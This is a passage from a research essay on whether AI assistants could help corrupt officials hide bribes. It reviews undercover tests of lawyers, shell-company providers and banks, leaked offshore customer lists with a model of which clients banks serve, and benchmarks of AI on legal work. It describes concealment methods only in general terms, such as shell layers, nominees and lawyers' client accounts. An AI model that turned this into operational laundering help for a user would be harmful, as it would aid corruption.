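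None of the firms took the minister on as a client, but the investigator never asked them to. Global Witness reports that every lawyer who made suggestions also said they would have to check the minister first. CBS News noted that two of them gave no sign that they planned to do the checks themselves. The test therefore shows what lawyers will tell a stranger at a first meeting, but not how many would have taken him on.

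General advice to a stranger is also what an AI assistant can most easily give, but some of the lawyers offered more. Two suggested passing the money through their firm's own client account, and one of them said he could act as trustee and open a bank account himself. The lawyers at one firm put their fees at US$50,000 to US$100,000. A lawyer at another firm asked for a phone number and refused to discuss the matter by email because "that's how you catch people," whereas a conversation with an AI assistant is usually in writing from the start.

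The figure of 12 in 13 covers only the New York law firms that met the investigator, so it does not show what share of the city's firms would help a corrupt minister. The other 37 firms never met the investigator, which The Law for Lawyers Today, a blog on legal ethics, called the good news. Some of them may have been suspicious, and others may have been too busy to deal with a stranger's call.

### Two censures and a new rule

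The best-known lawyer on film was James Silkenat, then president of the American Bar Association. He and his colleague Hugh Finnegan were also among the most cautious. They said they would need to be sure that nobody had committed a crime, and Finnegan said the firm would have to report any crime, although American lawyers have no general duty to do so. They still described how layers of companies could hide an owner. ABA Journal's *Group goes undercover at 13 law firms* quotes a statement in which Silkenat said this information was "basic and generic and obtainable through a Google search". He also said he and Finnegan had agreed after the meeting not to deal with Kayser again.

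Experts on legal ethics differed over what a lawyer should do at a first meeting. Stephen Gillers, whose opinion Silkenat cited, thought a first meeting was ordinarily the wrong place to accuse someone of breaking the law. William Simon and John Leubsdorf, whom Global Witness consulted, agreed that Silkenat and Finnegan had broken no rules. But they thought three of the other lawyers would have broken the rules if the request had been real, because those lawyers had suggested ways to structure the transactions without seriously trying to find out whether the transactions were lawful. Simon and Leubsdorf expected some lawyers to disagree, since the rules were ambiguous.

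A New York court, the Appellate Division, First Department, later publicly censured two of those three, a formal reprimand that leaves a lawyer free to practise. In *Matter of Jankoff* (2018), John Jankoff admitted counselling a client to do something he knew was illegal or fraudulent, and misrepresenting his own experience to keep the client interested. Four months later, in *Matter of Koplik* (2019), the court censured Marc Koplik, who had told the investigator that American lawyers do not go to jail "because we run the country". Both men had cooperated and agreed to the penalty, and the court accepted that each case involved a single conversation that went no further. The first censure came about four years after the meetings.

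The American Bar Association's 2023 rule on examining clients addresses the same weakness. Its delegates passed the rule by 216 votes to 102, according to Money Laundering News' *American Bar Association Revises Model Rule of Professional Conduct* (2023). Under the association's *Revised Resolution 100* (2023), lawyers should ask more questions when the risk is higher, considering who owns a client company, which countries are involved and whose money will pass through the lawyer's account. They may need to ask new questions if, for example, a client who has always bought local property with a loan from a local bank now wants several layers of companies in another state. Supporters argued that the rule would serve the government's aims without federal regulation, according to ABA Journal's *House of Delegates amends rule to address anti-money-laundering efforts* (2023).

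The rule might not have made much difference in New York, because it governs whether a lawyer may accept or keep a client, and the lawyers who made suggestions had said they would run checks before accepting this one. Simon and Leubsdorf had recommended changing a different rule, the ban on assisting crime, so that it explicitly covered people who are not yet clients. American Bar Association committees circulated a draft amendment to that rule in 2022, according to the association's page on *Revised Resolution 100*, but the association amended the rule on accepting clients instead.

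According to Gross's *The Amendments to Rule 1.16* (2026), New York adopted its own version of the rule from 1 July 2026, and it goes further than the national model. Washington State's bar governors backed amending Rule 1.16(a) in January 2025 (WSBA, *Suggested Amendments to Rule of Professional Conduct 1.16(a)*).

### 7,466 emails from invented consultants

Thirteen firms in one city are too few to show how often professionals refuse. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a much larger test in 2011 and 2012, which they reported in *Global Shell Games*. They searched Google for company formation providers in every country and found 3,773 in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Some were specialist formation agents and others were law firms.

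The researchers sent the providers 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. Nearly all the emails asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

The researchers randomly assigned each provider one version of the email. In the basic version, the customer came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from one of eight countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Equatorial Guinea or Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third customer lived in Saudi Arabia and advised Muslim charities, which the researchers intended as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions kept the basic customer but added a reminder of FATF's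 identification rule, a warning about penalties, or an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the wording, unless the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Two people independently classified each reply, and a senior researcher settled any disagreements. A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, such as a passport. It complied partially if it asked for some identification but not a certified copy. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any identification. The other two outcomes were a refusal, for whatever reason, and no reply.

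Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of all replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any. One American provider offered the customer with supposed terrorist links an anonymous company for an extra US$25.

The 22% figure understates how often willing providers required no identification, because the total includes refusals. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives slightly revised totals for the first round, with 2,781 replies, including 747 refusals and 616 offers that required no identification. Among the providers willing to do business, about 30% did not ask for identification.

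### The Dodgy Shopping Count

Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without identification. It is one divided by the share of all approaches that produced such an offer, counting unanswered emails as failures. In the first round that share was 8.7%, which gives a count of about 11.5, though the researchers report it as 11.

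If each email has the same 8.7% chance of getting such an offer and the results are independent, a customer who sends eight emails has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one.

A customer would have to approach an average of 25 providers in tax havens to find one offering an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in the rich OECD countries that usually criticise tax havens. Specialist formation agents in the United States were the easiest source anywhere except Kenya. Of the 1,722 providers in a separate American sample, only ten asked for certified identification. American law firms looked better, but largely because 83% of the emails to them went unanswered.

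Whether providers in poorer countries comply better than those in rich ones depends on the measure. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed the part of the experiment that used customers from low-corruption countries. In tax havens, 35.5% of replies fell short of full compliance, compared with 51.2% in OECD countries and 55.6% in developing ones. Providers in developing countries were less likely than those in rich ones to sell a company without requiring any identification, but they often accepted uncertified documents.

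Allred and colleagues also compared the providers' behaviour with FATF's official ratings of their countries. The ratings barely predicted what providers did for two of the three relevant rules, and explained less than 4% of the variation for the rule on identifying companies' owners. A good score for a country's laws is therefore a poor guide to what its formation agents will ask a customer.

Seychelles shows the limits of a good result in this test. Among places that received at least 25 approaches, it was one of eight where no provider offered a company without identification. Yet in 2015 Mossack Fonseca knew the owners of hardly any of its Seychelles companies. Both findings can be true because the invented consultants were buying directly, while Mossack Fonseca sold mostly to other professionals.

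### What suspicion, warnings and money changed

The percentages below come from the international sample, which left out most of the American providers.

| Email version | No identification required | Some identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
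| Reminder of the rule | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Warning of penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Extra pay | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

When the customer showed signs of corruption, the share of providers who did not reply rose by about nine percentage points. Because assignment was random, most of that increase was probably a reaction to the customer. But the share offering to set up a company without requiring identification stayed at about 9%, so a corrupt customer was no less likely to find a careless agent. The additional non-replies seem to have come from providers who would otherwise have asked for documents or refused openly.

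Requests for certified identification fell when the customer looked corrupt, but fewer providers replied to that customer at all. Among those who did, 33% asked for certified documents, compared with 34% for the basic customer. Findley and colleagues found the fall particularly worrying, but the similar rates among providers who replied make it less alarming. This comparison is only rough, since providers who answer a suspicious email may differ from those who answer an ordinary one.

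Providers took signs of terrorism more seriously than signs of corruption. Offers made without requiring identification fell to 5.4% internationally, and from 11.1% to 5.7% in the American sample. Some careless agents could evidently recognise a risk, but signs of corruption did not deter them.

Reminding providers of the rule made no clear difference to what they did, although Allred and colleagues report that about 70% of firms in a later survey had not known about the international standards. A warning about penalties did not significantly reduce anonymous offers either. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, perhaps because American firms fear their tax authority more than they fear FATF.

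In the *Global Shell Games* tests, offering providers more money did not make an anonymous company easier to get. Requests for certified identification fell significantly, from 18.9% to 14.2%. But offers to set up a company without any identification also fell, though that drop could be due to chance, and silence and refusals rose slightly. The extra money may have made some providers suspect a trap or a scam. *Global Shell Games* concludes that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed" to break the rules, but these results support only a weaker conclusion.

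### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, making about 5,400 approaches to providers from a new list of more than 6,000. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, so the Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10. Requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They searched more thoroughly the second time, which may have brought in more firms that serve only local customers and never answer foreigners. Some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had also closed, and new ones had opened. Outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5% of approaches, an improvement that the count leaves out. The results are poor evidence that things got worse, but they give no sign that a decade of new rules had made anonymous companies harder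 to buy.

The researchers could only speculate about the reasons. Several governments had created public registers of beneficial owners but did not verify what people entered. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Neither round of tests covered the identity checks that Britain introduced in November 2025. Those checks should at least stop entries like that one.

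### Asking banks for an account

A shell company usually needs a bank account to receive large payments. In *Banking bad?*, an experiment published in 2025, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and sent thousands of emails requesting business accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless.

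The banks were about equally likely to reply to risky and harmless companies, offer them service and identify their owners properly. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that banks weigh profit against risk. Findley and colleagues think the banks may just have been following routines.

A bank that ignored every emailed request from an unknown company, or demanded a passport from every customer, would treat corrupt and honest applicants alike, but it would not be lax. The experiment suggests that banks are not following FATF's principle that they should examine risky customers more closely, but it does not show that a corrupt official can easily open an account.

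If bank staff mostly follow a routine, they may care more about whether an application is complete than about whether it makes sense. An AI assistant could help complete the application, but it could not supply an identity document. A bank that checks every customer's identity would still learn the official's name unless he had found a nominee.

### What an emailed offer does not prove

*Global Shell Games* collected offers in both rounds without buying any companies. In the first round, the researchers thanked each provider that answered and said they no longer needed its services. Some providers might have asked for a passport if the exchange had continued.

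Allred and colleagues doubt that many providers would have changed their requirements later. In an earlier test, Sharman had followed the process to the last step with 45 providers and bought three companies, in Nevada, Britain and Seychelles. None of the 45 changed its requirements during the process. Formation agents also told the researchers in interviews that they want all the documents as early as possible, because chasing them later costs money. This evidence supports the researchers' view, but 45 firms are a small sample, and Sharman bought his three companies in his own name.

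The invented consultants also never admitted to a crime. Wanting privacy and living in Uzbekistan are both lawful. A provider who sold a company to such a customer had ignored a warning sign, but might still have refused to hide a bribe. The New York test came closer to measuring whether firms would refuse to do that, but it covered far fewer of them.

Another difficulty is that about 60% of the emails in each round went unanswered. If most of those were quiet refusals, the rules would be working much better than the replies suggest. In the first round, the researchers checked by sending the silent firms a harmless message under another name, asking little more than whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not answer that either, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with the customer.

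The researchers could test only firms they found, and they wrote in English. Allred and colleagues expect less visible providers to be less careful, because the authorities are less likely to look at them. If so, a customer with the right contacts would find a willing provider more easily than the invented consultants did. A customer's own accountant could also react quite differently from a provider who receives an email from a stranger.

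### What was already on sale

Both rounds ended before AI assistants were widely used. A basic shell company already cost only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and in many countries a customer could order one online and have it within hours or days. Providers were also easy to find, since the researchers had used Google. An AI assistant that finds a formation agent and writes the enquiry therefore adds very little to what its user could already do. An AI agent could send many more enquiries, but since roughly one approach in ten succeeded, a patient person could send enough in an afternoon.

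Kraakman thought gatekeeping would fail in this situation. In the first round, 27% of the replies were refusals, for reasons that ranged from suspicion to being too busy. Each refusal delayed the customer by a few minutes, because he could buy the company from another provider. An AI assistant's refusal to help with this step would also cause only a short delay, however firm it was. How often AI systems refuse matters more for services that are harder to buy.

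Know-how may be one of them, although Silkenat's defence suggests otherwise. If anyone could have found what he told Kayser through Google in 2014, an AI assistant that repeats it mainly adds convenience. But Silkenat had an obvious reason to play down his advice, and a search engine only helps people who know what to look for. An AI assistant can ask about a user's circumstances and explain what applies to them. That would help an official who has never heard of a beneficial owner more than a minister who has a New York lawyer.

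He would also save more relative to what he has. Koplik's firm quoted US$50,000 to US$100,000 to arrange purchases for a man with tens of millions. The same fee would take a quarter to a half of the US$200,000 bribe in the road-repair case, so the official would probably go without a lawyer or look for a much cheaper one.

But the New York lawyers offered the use of their own names and bank accounts as well as advice. In *Global Shell Games*, one American provider told the customer that his business could well be a front for terrorism, then explained that a useful Florida company would need somebody local to lend their name and open the bank accounts. He would not consider doing that for less than US$5,000 a month.

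## Who is served now: evidence from leaked customer lists

The best evidence on who buys secrecy comes from leaks, because providers do not publish their customer lists. Undercover tests show only what sellers will offer a stranger.

Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, matched leaked customer lists to official wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the wealth Scandinavians held in tax havens. They studied tax evasion, but the services overlap with those used in bribery cases, and one of their lists came from Mossack Fonseca.

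### Three lists and a wealth ranking

The largest leak came from HSBC's private bank in Switzerland. In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at the bank, copied the records of all 30,412 clients. He later gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. Scandinavian tax authorities matched about 90% of the accounts that seemed connected to their residents, which left 520 households for the study. In Denmark and Norway, 90 to 95% of the account holders had not declared the income from their accounts.

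The Panama Papers added 165 Norwegian and Swedish households that owned Mossack Fonseca companies, though the economists could not tell whether these owners had evaded tax. The third list contained 8,233 households in the same two countries that had used a tax amnesty, which reduces the penalties for people who come forward.

The table gives the percentage of households at each level of wealth that appeared on each list.

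| Position by wealth | HSBC account | Mossack Fonseca company | Tax amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Top 5% to top 1% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% to top 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.83 |
| Top 0.5% to top 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 4.31 |
| Top 0.1% to top 0.05% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Top 0.05% to top 0.01% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 11.49 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.94 | 1.19 | 13.77 |

In 2006 a Scandinavian household needed about US$2 million to be in the richest 1%, US$9.1 million for the richest 0.1% and US$44.5 million for the richest 0.01%. The HSBC percentages are low because the bank held only about 2% of the world's offshore wealth. At every wealth level, its clients kept an average of about 40% of their wealth there, so the largest fortunes accounted for most of the money.

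The HSBC and Mossack Fonseca figures for the richest 0.01% are based on very few households, about ten and nine respectively, calculated from the percentages. The amnesty figure is more reliable because it is based on about 104 households, although people who come forward under an amnesty may differ from those who stay hidden.

When clients are counted instead of money, the same percentages imply that about two-thirds of the HSBC households, and three-fifths of those in the amnesties, were outside the richest 1%. Households with less than US$2 million were very unlikely to have a hidden account, but they are so numerous that they still made up most of the customers.

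Dutch records show even less concentration. *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality* (Leenders, Lejour and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 27,000 people who used the Netherlands' amnesty between 2002 and 2018. The richest 0.01% owned 7% of the money declared, compared with 48% in Norway. The mean amount hidden was €435,000, but the median was only €143,000, not far from the US$200,000 bribe in the road-repair example. The published version (2023) reports that 67% of the hidden wealth belonged to the "merely rich", households in the top 10% but below the top 0.1%.

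The Dutch economists suggest that the very richest may have faced low taxes at home, moved abroad, or used methods too sophisticated for the amnesty to reveal. The last explanation would help reconcile the Dutch and Scandinavian results. Less wealthy households often used a bank in Belgium. More than two-thirds of the money the amnesty revealed in Belgium belonged to people outside the richest 1%, compared with 23% of the money in Switzerland.

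### A model of who gets served

The standard economic theory of tax evasion predicts that the very rich evade less than others, because tax authorities audit them more often. The cost of a shell company doesn't explain the Scandinavian pattern either, since a few hundred dollars would not deter someone with US$5 million. Alstadsæter and colleagues therefore looked at the sellers, and the working-paper version, *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017), gives their full model.

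The model has a single bank that sells concealment. Each household has wealth *y* and will pay up to θ for every dollar it hides, roughly the tax it saves. The bank serves a share *s* of all households and has a λ*s* chance of being caught, so λ measures how much each extra client adds to that risk. If caught, the bank pays a fine equal to a fraction φ of all the money it manages.

Every client adds the same risk, but a richer one pays more, so the bank starts with the richest household and works down. Let *k*(*s*) be the total wealth of the richest share *s*. The bank's expected profit is then

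π = θ*k*(*s*) − λ*s*φ*k*(*s*)

The first term is the bank's fees and the second is its expected fine. The bank should stop adding clients when the next one would bring in exactly as much as he adds to the expected fine:

θ*k*′(*s*) = λφ[*k*(*s*) + *sk*′(*s*)]

The left side is the new client's fee. The right side has two parts, because he raises the chance of a fine on everyone's money and also adds his own money to the amount at risk. Dividing both sides by *k*′(*s*) gives

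θ = (1 + 1/ε)φλ*s*\*

Here *s*\* is the most profitable share to serve, and ε is the percentage by which the bank's assets grow when its number of clients grows by 1%.

Large fortunes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, a curve whose shape depends on one number, *a*. The lower *a* is, the more unequal the fortunes are. With that curve, ε equals (*a* − 1)/*a*, and the answer becomes

*s*\* = θ / [(1 + *a*/(*a* − 1))λφ]

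A typical value of *a* for wealth is 1.5, which makes the bracket equal to 4 and leaves *s*\* = θ/(4λφ). The bank serves a smaller share of households if each client exposes it more, if the fine is larger, or if wealth is more unequal. Greater inequality lets it earn most of the available fees from a handful of people. It keeps everyone else out by quoting a price they will not pay, much as real private banks do by requiring a minimum deposit of, for example, US$10 million.

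### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country has ten million households. The bank charges 2% of the money it hides (θ = 0.02), and the fine would be half the money hidden (φ = 0.5). Let λ be 100, so serving 1,000 households gives the bank a 1% chance of being caught. These numbers are invented, but the starting point for wealth comes from Scandinavia, where the richest 0.01% begins at US$44.5 million.

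The formula gives *s*\* = 0.02/(4 × 100 × 0.5) = 0.0001. The bank serves 0.01% of households, or 1,000 clients, who own about US$133.5 billion between them.

One more client would raise the bank's chance of being caught by 0.001 percentage points. But the fine on the existing clients' money would be US$66.75 billion, so that increase adds US$667,500 to the bank's expected fines, however little the new client brings. A client with US$44.5 million would pay US$890,000 in fees and add another US$222,500 in expected fines on his own money, so the bank would break even. A client with US$2 million would pay US$40,000 and cost the bank more than sixteen times that in expected fines.

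Now suppose that something makes each client less dangerous to the bank:

| Exposure per client (λ) | Households served | Share of all households | Wealth of the poorest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | US$44.5 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | US$9.6 million |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | US$2.1 million |

The last two cutoffs come from the Pareto curve and are close to the real Scandinavian ones of US$9.1 million and US$2.0 million. In every row the bank's total chance of being caught is still 1%, because it uses all the extra safety to take on more clients.

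When the exposure λ falls by a factor of 100, the cutoff falls by a factor of only about 21. λ would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 for the bank to serve the richest tenth of households, which in Scandinavia began at about US$600,000. The curve fits poorly at such low levels of wealth, but an official whose only fortune is a US$200,000 bribe would probably be too poor to interest this bank even then.

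### Could AI lower the exposure?

Alstadsæter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that blockchain or better internal IT systems could reduce λ and make evasion "accessible to less wealthy individuals". AI could go further. A corrupt adviser who uses software instead of assistants has fewer colleagues who might talk. A client who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no adviser, so nobody weighs his fee against the risk of taking him on.

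The strongest theoretical argument that AI could widen access to concealment is that sellers may turn away smaller clients for fear of exposure. If so, cheaper companies would not give those clients access, but an AI adviser that risks nothing from exposure might.

There is reason for caution about the first part of this argument. Falciani, who leaked the data behind the study, was a systems engineer, and a bank that replaces its advisers with software still needs systems engineers.

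Cryptocurrency offers a partial test of what happens when people can hide income without a private banker. *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (Boas and Barake, 2024) compares the transactions of all 28,334 customers of Denmark's three crypto exchanges with their tax returns. It classes people who sold cryptocurrency as noncompliant if they reported neither a gain nor a loss. In 2017, close to 90% of sellers were noncompliant in every tenth of the wealth distribution. Unlike in the offshore data, noncompliance did not rise steeply with wealth.

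Boas and Barake conclude that the technology greatly lowers the barriers to supplying evasion. That fits the model, but leaving a number off a tax return takes no skill, and some investors may not have known they owed anything. The sums were also small. Sellers in the poorer half sold an average of about US$3,000 worth a year. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Crypto Tax Evasion* reports that 88% of holders in Norway did not declare their cryptocurrency, and that the average tax evaded was between US$200 and US$1,087. IFC Review's *Crypto assets and the tax compliance challenge* gives another Norwegian estimate, with an undeclared share of 60% and the poorer half of earners the least likely to report.

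The Danish investors also reacted when domestic exchanges had to hand over customer records in 2019. Over the next three years, those exchanges' customers reported additional gains equal to about a quarter of what they had probably earned. But some moved to foreign exchanges that did not report to Denmark. Among investors who already used both kinds, foreign activity rose by an amount equal to about a third of their earlier domestic activity. People who want secrecy may likewise choose software that does not have to report them over a lawyer who does.

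### Where the model stops fitting

Most of the customers on the leaked lists were outside the richest 1%, and most of the very richest households were on none of the lists. In the model, by contrast, the bank serves every household above the cutoff and none below it. Alstadsæter and colleagues think that some of the older, moderately wealthy clients may date from the 1950s and 1960s, when fortunes were more equal and Swiss banks had reason to accept smaller ones. More recent changes at HSBC's Swiss bank fit the model better. Between 2006 and 2014 it lost about two-thirds of its clients, while its average account grew from US$3.7 million to US$6.6 million. The leak surely caused part of the loss of clients.

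A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that the bank in the model holds the money. It faces a fine because it has the accounts and its records name the owners. An AI assistant can replace the person who explains what to do, but it doesn't make keeping a corrupt official's account any safer for the bank. If the bank's risk sets the cutoff for who is served, free advice won't change that cutoff.

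AI could still help if it made a complicit bank unnecessary. Ordinary banks routinely accept clients with US$200,000, and they do not charge for secrecy because they do not knowingly provide it. A client with a plausible company and consistent paperwork might satisfy such a bank. Whether this works depends on how carefully the bank checks, which the model does not include.

Tax evasion also differs from bribery in what the client stands to lose. In the model, every household will pay the same θ per dollar, because the benefit of hiding money is the tax saved. An official hiding a bribe may also be trying to stay out of prison and keep his job, so he might pay far more than 2%. A higher θ makes smaller clients worth serving even without AI. But a bank that knows the money is a bribe may expect a heavier penalty, which would push the cutoff back up.

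*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation for why the rich hide more, based on the taxpayer's decision instead of the bank's. It assumes that taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to reduce their chance of being caught. High earners find this worthwhile because they have more to hide and face more audits. Alstadsæter and colleagues reject a simple version of this idea because shell companies are so cheap, but the price of the company may be the smallest part of the fixed cost, which also includes learning what to buy, finding someone to trust and keeping the arrangement going for years.

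If the difficulty of learning and finding help keeps smaller clients out, a good AI assistant could bring in many of them by making both easier. If the obstacle is the bank's exposure, the same assistant would change little. The Scandinavian data cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be true. The Dutch amnesty is some evidence that neither obstacle used to be very high for people with modest savings, because a Belgian account required little know-how. Until the early 2000s, tax havens gave foreign tax authorities almost no information, so the chance of being caught was close to zero. Belgium began exchanging information in 2010, Luxembourg in 2015 and Switzerland in 2018. Savers who once needed only a bank across the border would now need something more complicated, so advice is more valuable to them.

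### Small firms in the enforcement record

Small companies rarely appear in foreign bribery cases. Among the sanctioned companies whose size the OECD could establish in 2014, only about 6% had fewer than 250 employees. Firms of that size make up 99% of businesses in the OECD area and provide about 60% of employment, according to Chain and Geromel (2023), who work on corruption at the OECD.

Most small firms never deal with a foreign government, so they shouldn't be expected to make up 99% of the cases, but the gap is still very wide. The OECD's *Raising Awareness and Preventing Corruption in SMEs* says that small and medium-sized firms typically face corruption risks comparable to those of larger companies, with fewer resources to manage them. This judgement about risk does not establish that smaller firms bribe as often as larger ones.

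Enforcement has grown since 2014 but has not settled the question. By the end of 2024, countries in the OECD's anti-bribery convention had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies through criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). These totals do not separate small companies from large ones, and sixteen of the countries had reported no sanctions of any kind. The cases also concern only bribes to foreign officials, so they would not include the road-repair contractor if he bribed someone in his own country's works department.

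The purposes of the bribes give a better idea of where small payers might be. In the 2014 study, 57% of cases involved public contracts, 12% customs clearance, 6% favourable tax treatment, 6% licences or permits, and 1% travel visas. Even a very small business may need some of these. But most of the money went to employees of state-owned companies, who took bribes in 27% of cases and received 80% of the total value. The largest scheme equalled nearly half the US$3.1 billion total for all cases with a known amount. A professional who earns a percentage would have good reason to prefer clients who pay large bribes.

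### Do small payers need an expert?

A driver who hands a customs officer US$20 needs no company, contract or bank account. Small bribes can also be gifts, payments to the official's relatives, or inflated invoices for real work. These methods mostly depend on the official trusting the payer to keep quiet, and legal advice does little to build that trust.

Prosecutions are a poor guide to how common each method is. Officials' relatives made up 3% of the intermediaries in the OECD's cases, but those cases were mostly large international schemes.

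Tax audits give indirect evidence on whether ordinary business owners need help to hide money. The Danish tax authority examined 18,985 randomly chosen taxpayers for three tax years between 2008 and 2012. It found errors in the returns of about 60% of the self-employed, compared with about 10% of employees and pensioners. Many of these errors were honest. When Alstadsæter and colleagues counted only deliberate ones, the share of all taxpayers found evading fell by about 90%. Still, the gap probably exists mainly because the self-employed report much of their own income, while employers and banks automatically report other people's. In the United States, Guyton and colleagues found that a common type of private company, whose owners pay the tax on its profits, left out about 20% of its net income.

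A business owner with unrecorded income can pay a bribe with money his accountant has never seen. The payment will not appear in his books, so he does not need an enabler to disguise it with a false consultancy agreement.

Paying a bribe becomes harder when it exceeds the payer's cash on hand or has to come out of a company with proper accounts. The contractor with a US$200,000 bribe is probably in that position, and the fee he would pay may be too small to interest an expensive lawyer. But people with similar sums have managed without experts, as the New York legislator Seminerio did for about ten years.

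Officials who take small bribes can also need advice that the people paying them do not. Suppose a customs officer takes US$20 from each of 40 drivers a day, 250 days a year. None of the drivers has anything worth hiding, but the officer collects US$200,000 a year, as much as the official in the works department. He can spend some of it on food and school fees, but if he buys a house or has to declare his assets, he needs to explain money that could not have come from his salary.

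Nobody knows how many officials in that position want advice and cannot get it. Customer lists cover people whom someone agreed to serve, amnesties attract people who had already hidden something, and prosecutions begin after someone discovers a bribe. None of these sources include officials who turned down a bribe because they didn't know where to put the money. Those officials are the most likely to change their minds if AI makes advice easier to get.

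## Whether AI has the skill: tests on lawful legal, tax and company work

No published study seems to have measured how much AI helps people conceal bribes. Researchers usually measure such help, called uplift, by comparing how well two groups do the same task when only one can use AI. They have done this repeatedly for weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials with human participants on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the results vary widely. In 2024 OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage in a trial with 100 experts and students. A 2026 trial found that newer models made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

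*FinSafetyBench* (2026) is closer in subject because it covers bribery, money laundering and false invoices. But it measures how harmful an AI system's answers are, and a harmful answer may just repeat what a user could find with a search engine.

The nearest evidence comes from tests on similar lawful work, such as legal research, contract drafting and tax planning. A consultancy agreement, for example, needs much the same clauses whether or not the consultant does any work. But some concealment skills have no lawful counterpart, and these tests do not cover them.

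### Law students with and without AI

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has helped run three randomized trials of AI on legal tasks. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reports the first, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer systems did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which students worked with o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers; Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources; or no AI. The trial involved 127 students at two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools helped most with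 complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes the third trial, which involved about 100 students. Those who used AI to draw together a set of legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those who worked without it. They also did better on a later task that everyone did without AI, so they seem to have learned something from the earlier help. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

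The gains for weak drafts suggest that an official with no legal training might benefit a good deal. But even a weak law student knows roughly what a legal memo should contain, and in the third trial the researchers supplied the sources. If an official just copies an AI assistant's answer, the situation is closer to the one in tests of an AI system working alone.

### Mostly right and completely right

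*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote each question around a new set of facts, with a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer had to include. The models could search the web and court decisions for up to three hours. Another AI model marked the answers. In an earlier trial, it had agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of points, while the attorneys had agreed with one another on 83%.

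An answer passed only if it included every required point and its citations were genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85% of the available marks. By October 2026 the best pass rate on this test had reached 55%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026).

A second test is closer to what a company lawyer does. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built a set of tasks in which an AI agent reads a client's files and produces legal documents. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, completed 27% of the tasks in full but met 96% of the individual requirements. It met 97% of the requirements in mergers and acquisitions, 98% in corporate governance, and 96% in trusts, estates and private client work.

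The two overall figures are compatible because small errors add up. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each requirement and its errors were independent, it would meet 35 in a row about 27% of the time. Human lawyers would fail some of these tasks too, and without their scores it is hard to judge how far behind the models are.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, a company that publishes its own legal tests. The best models scored 58% on its contract review test and 51% on its legal reasoning test, in which no model completed a whole case.

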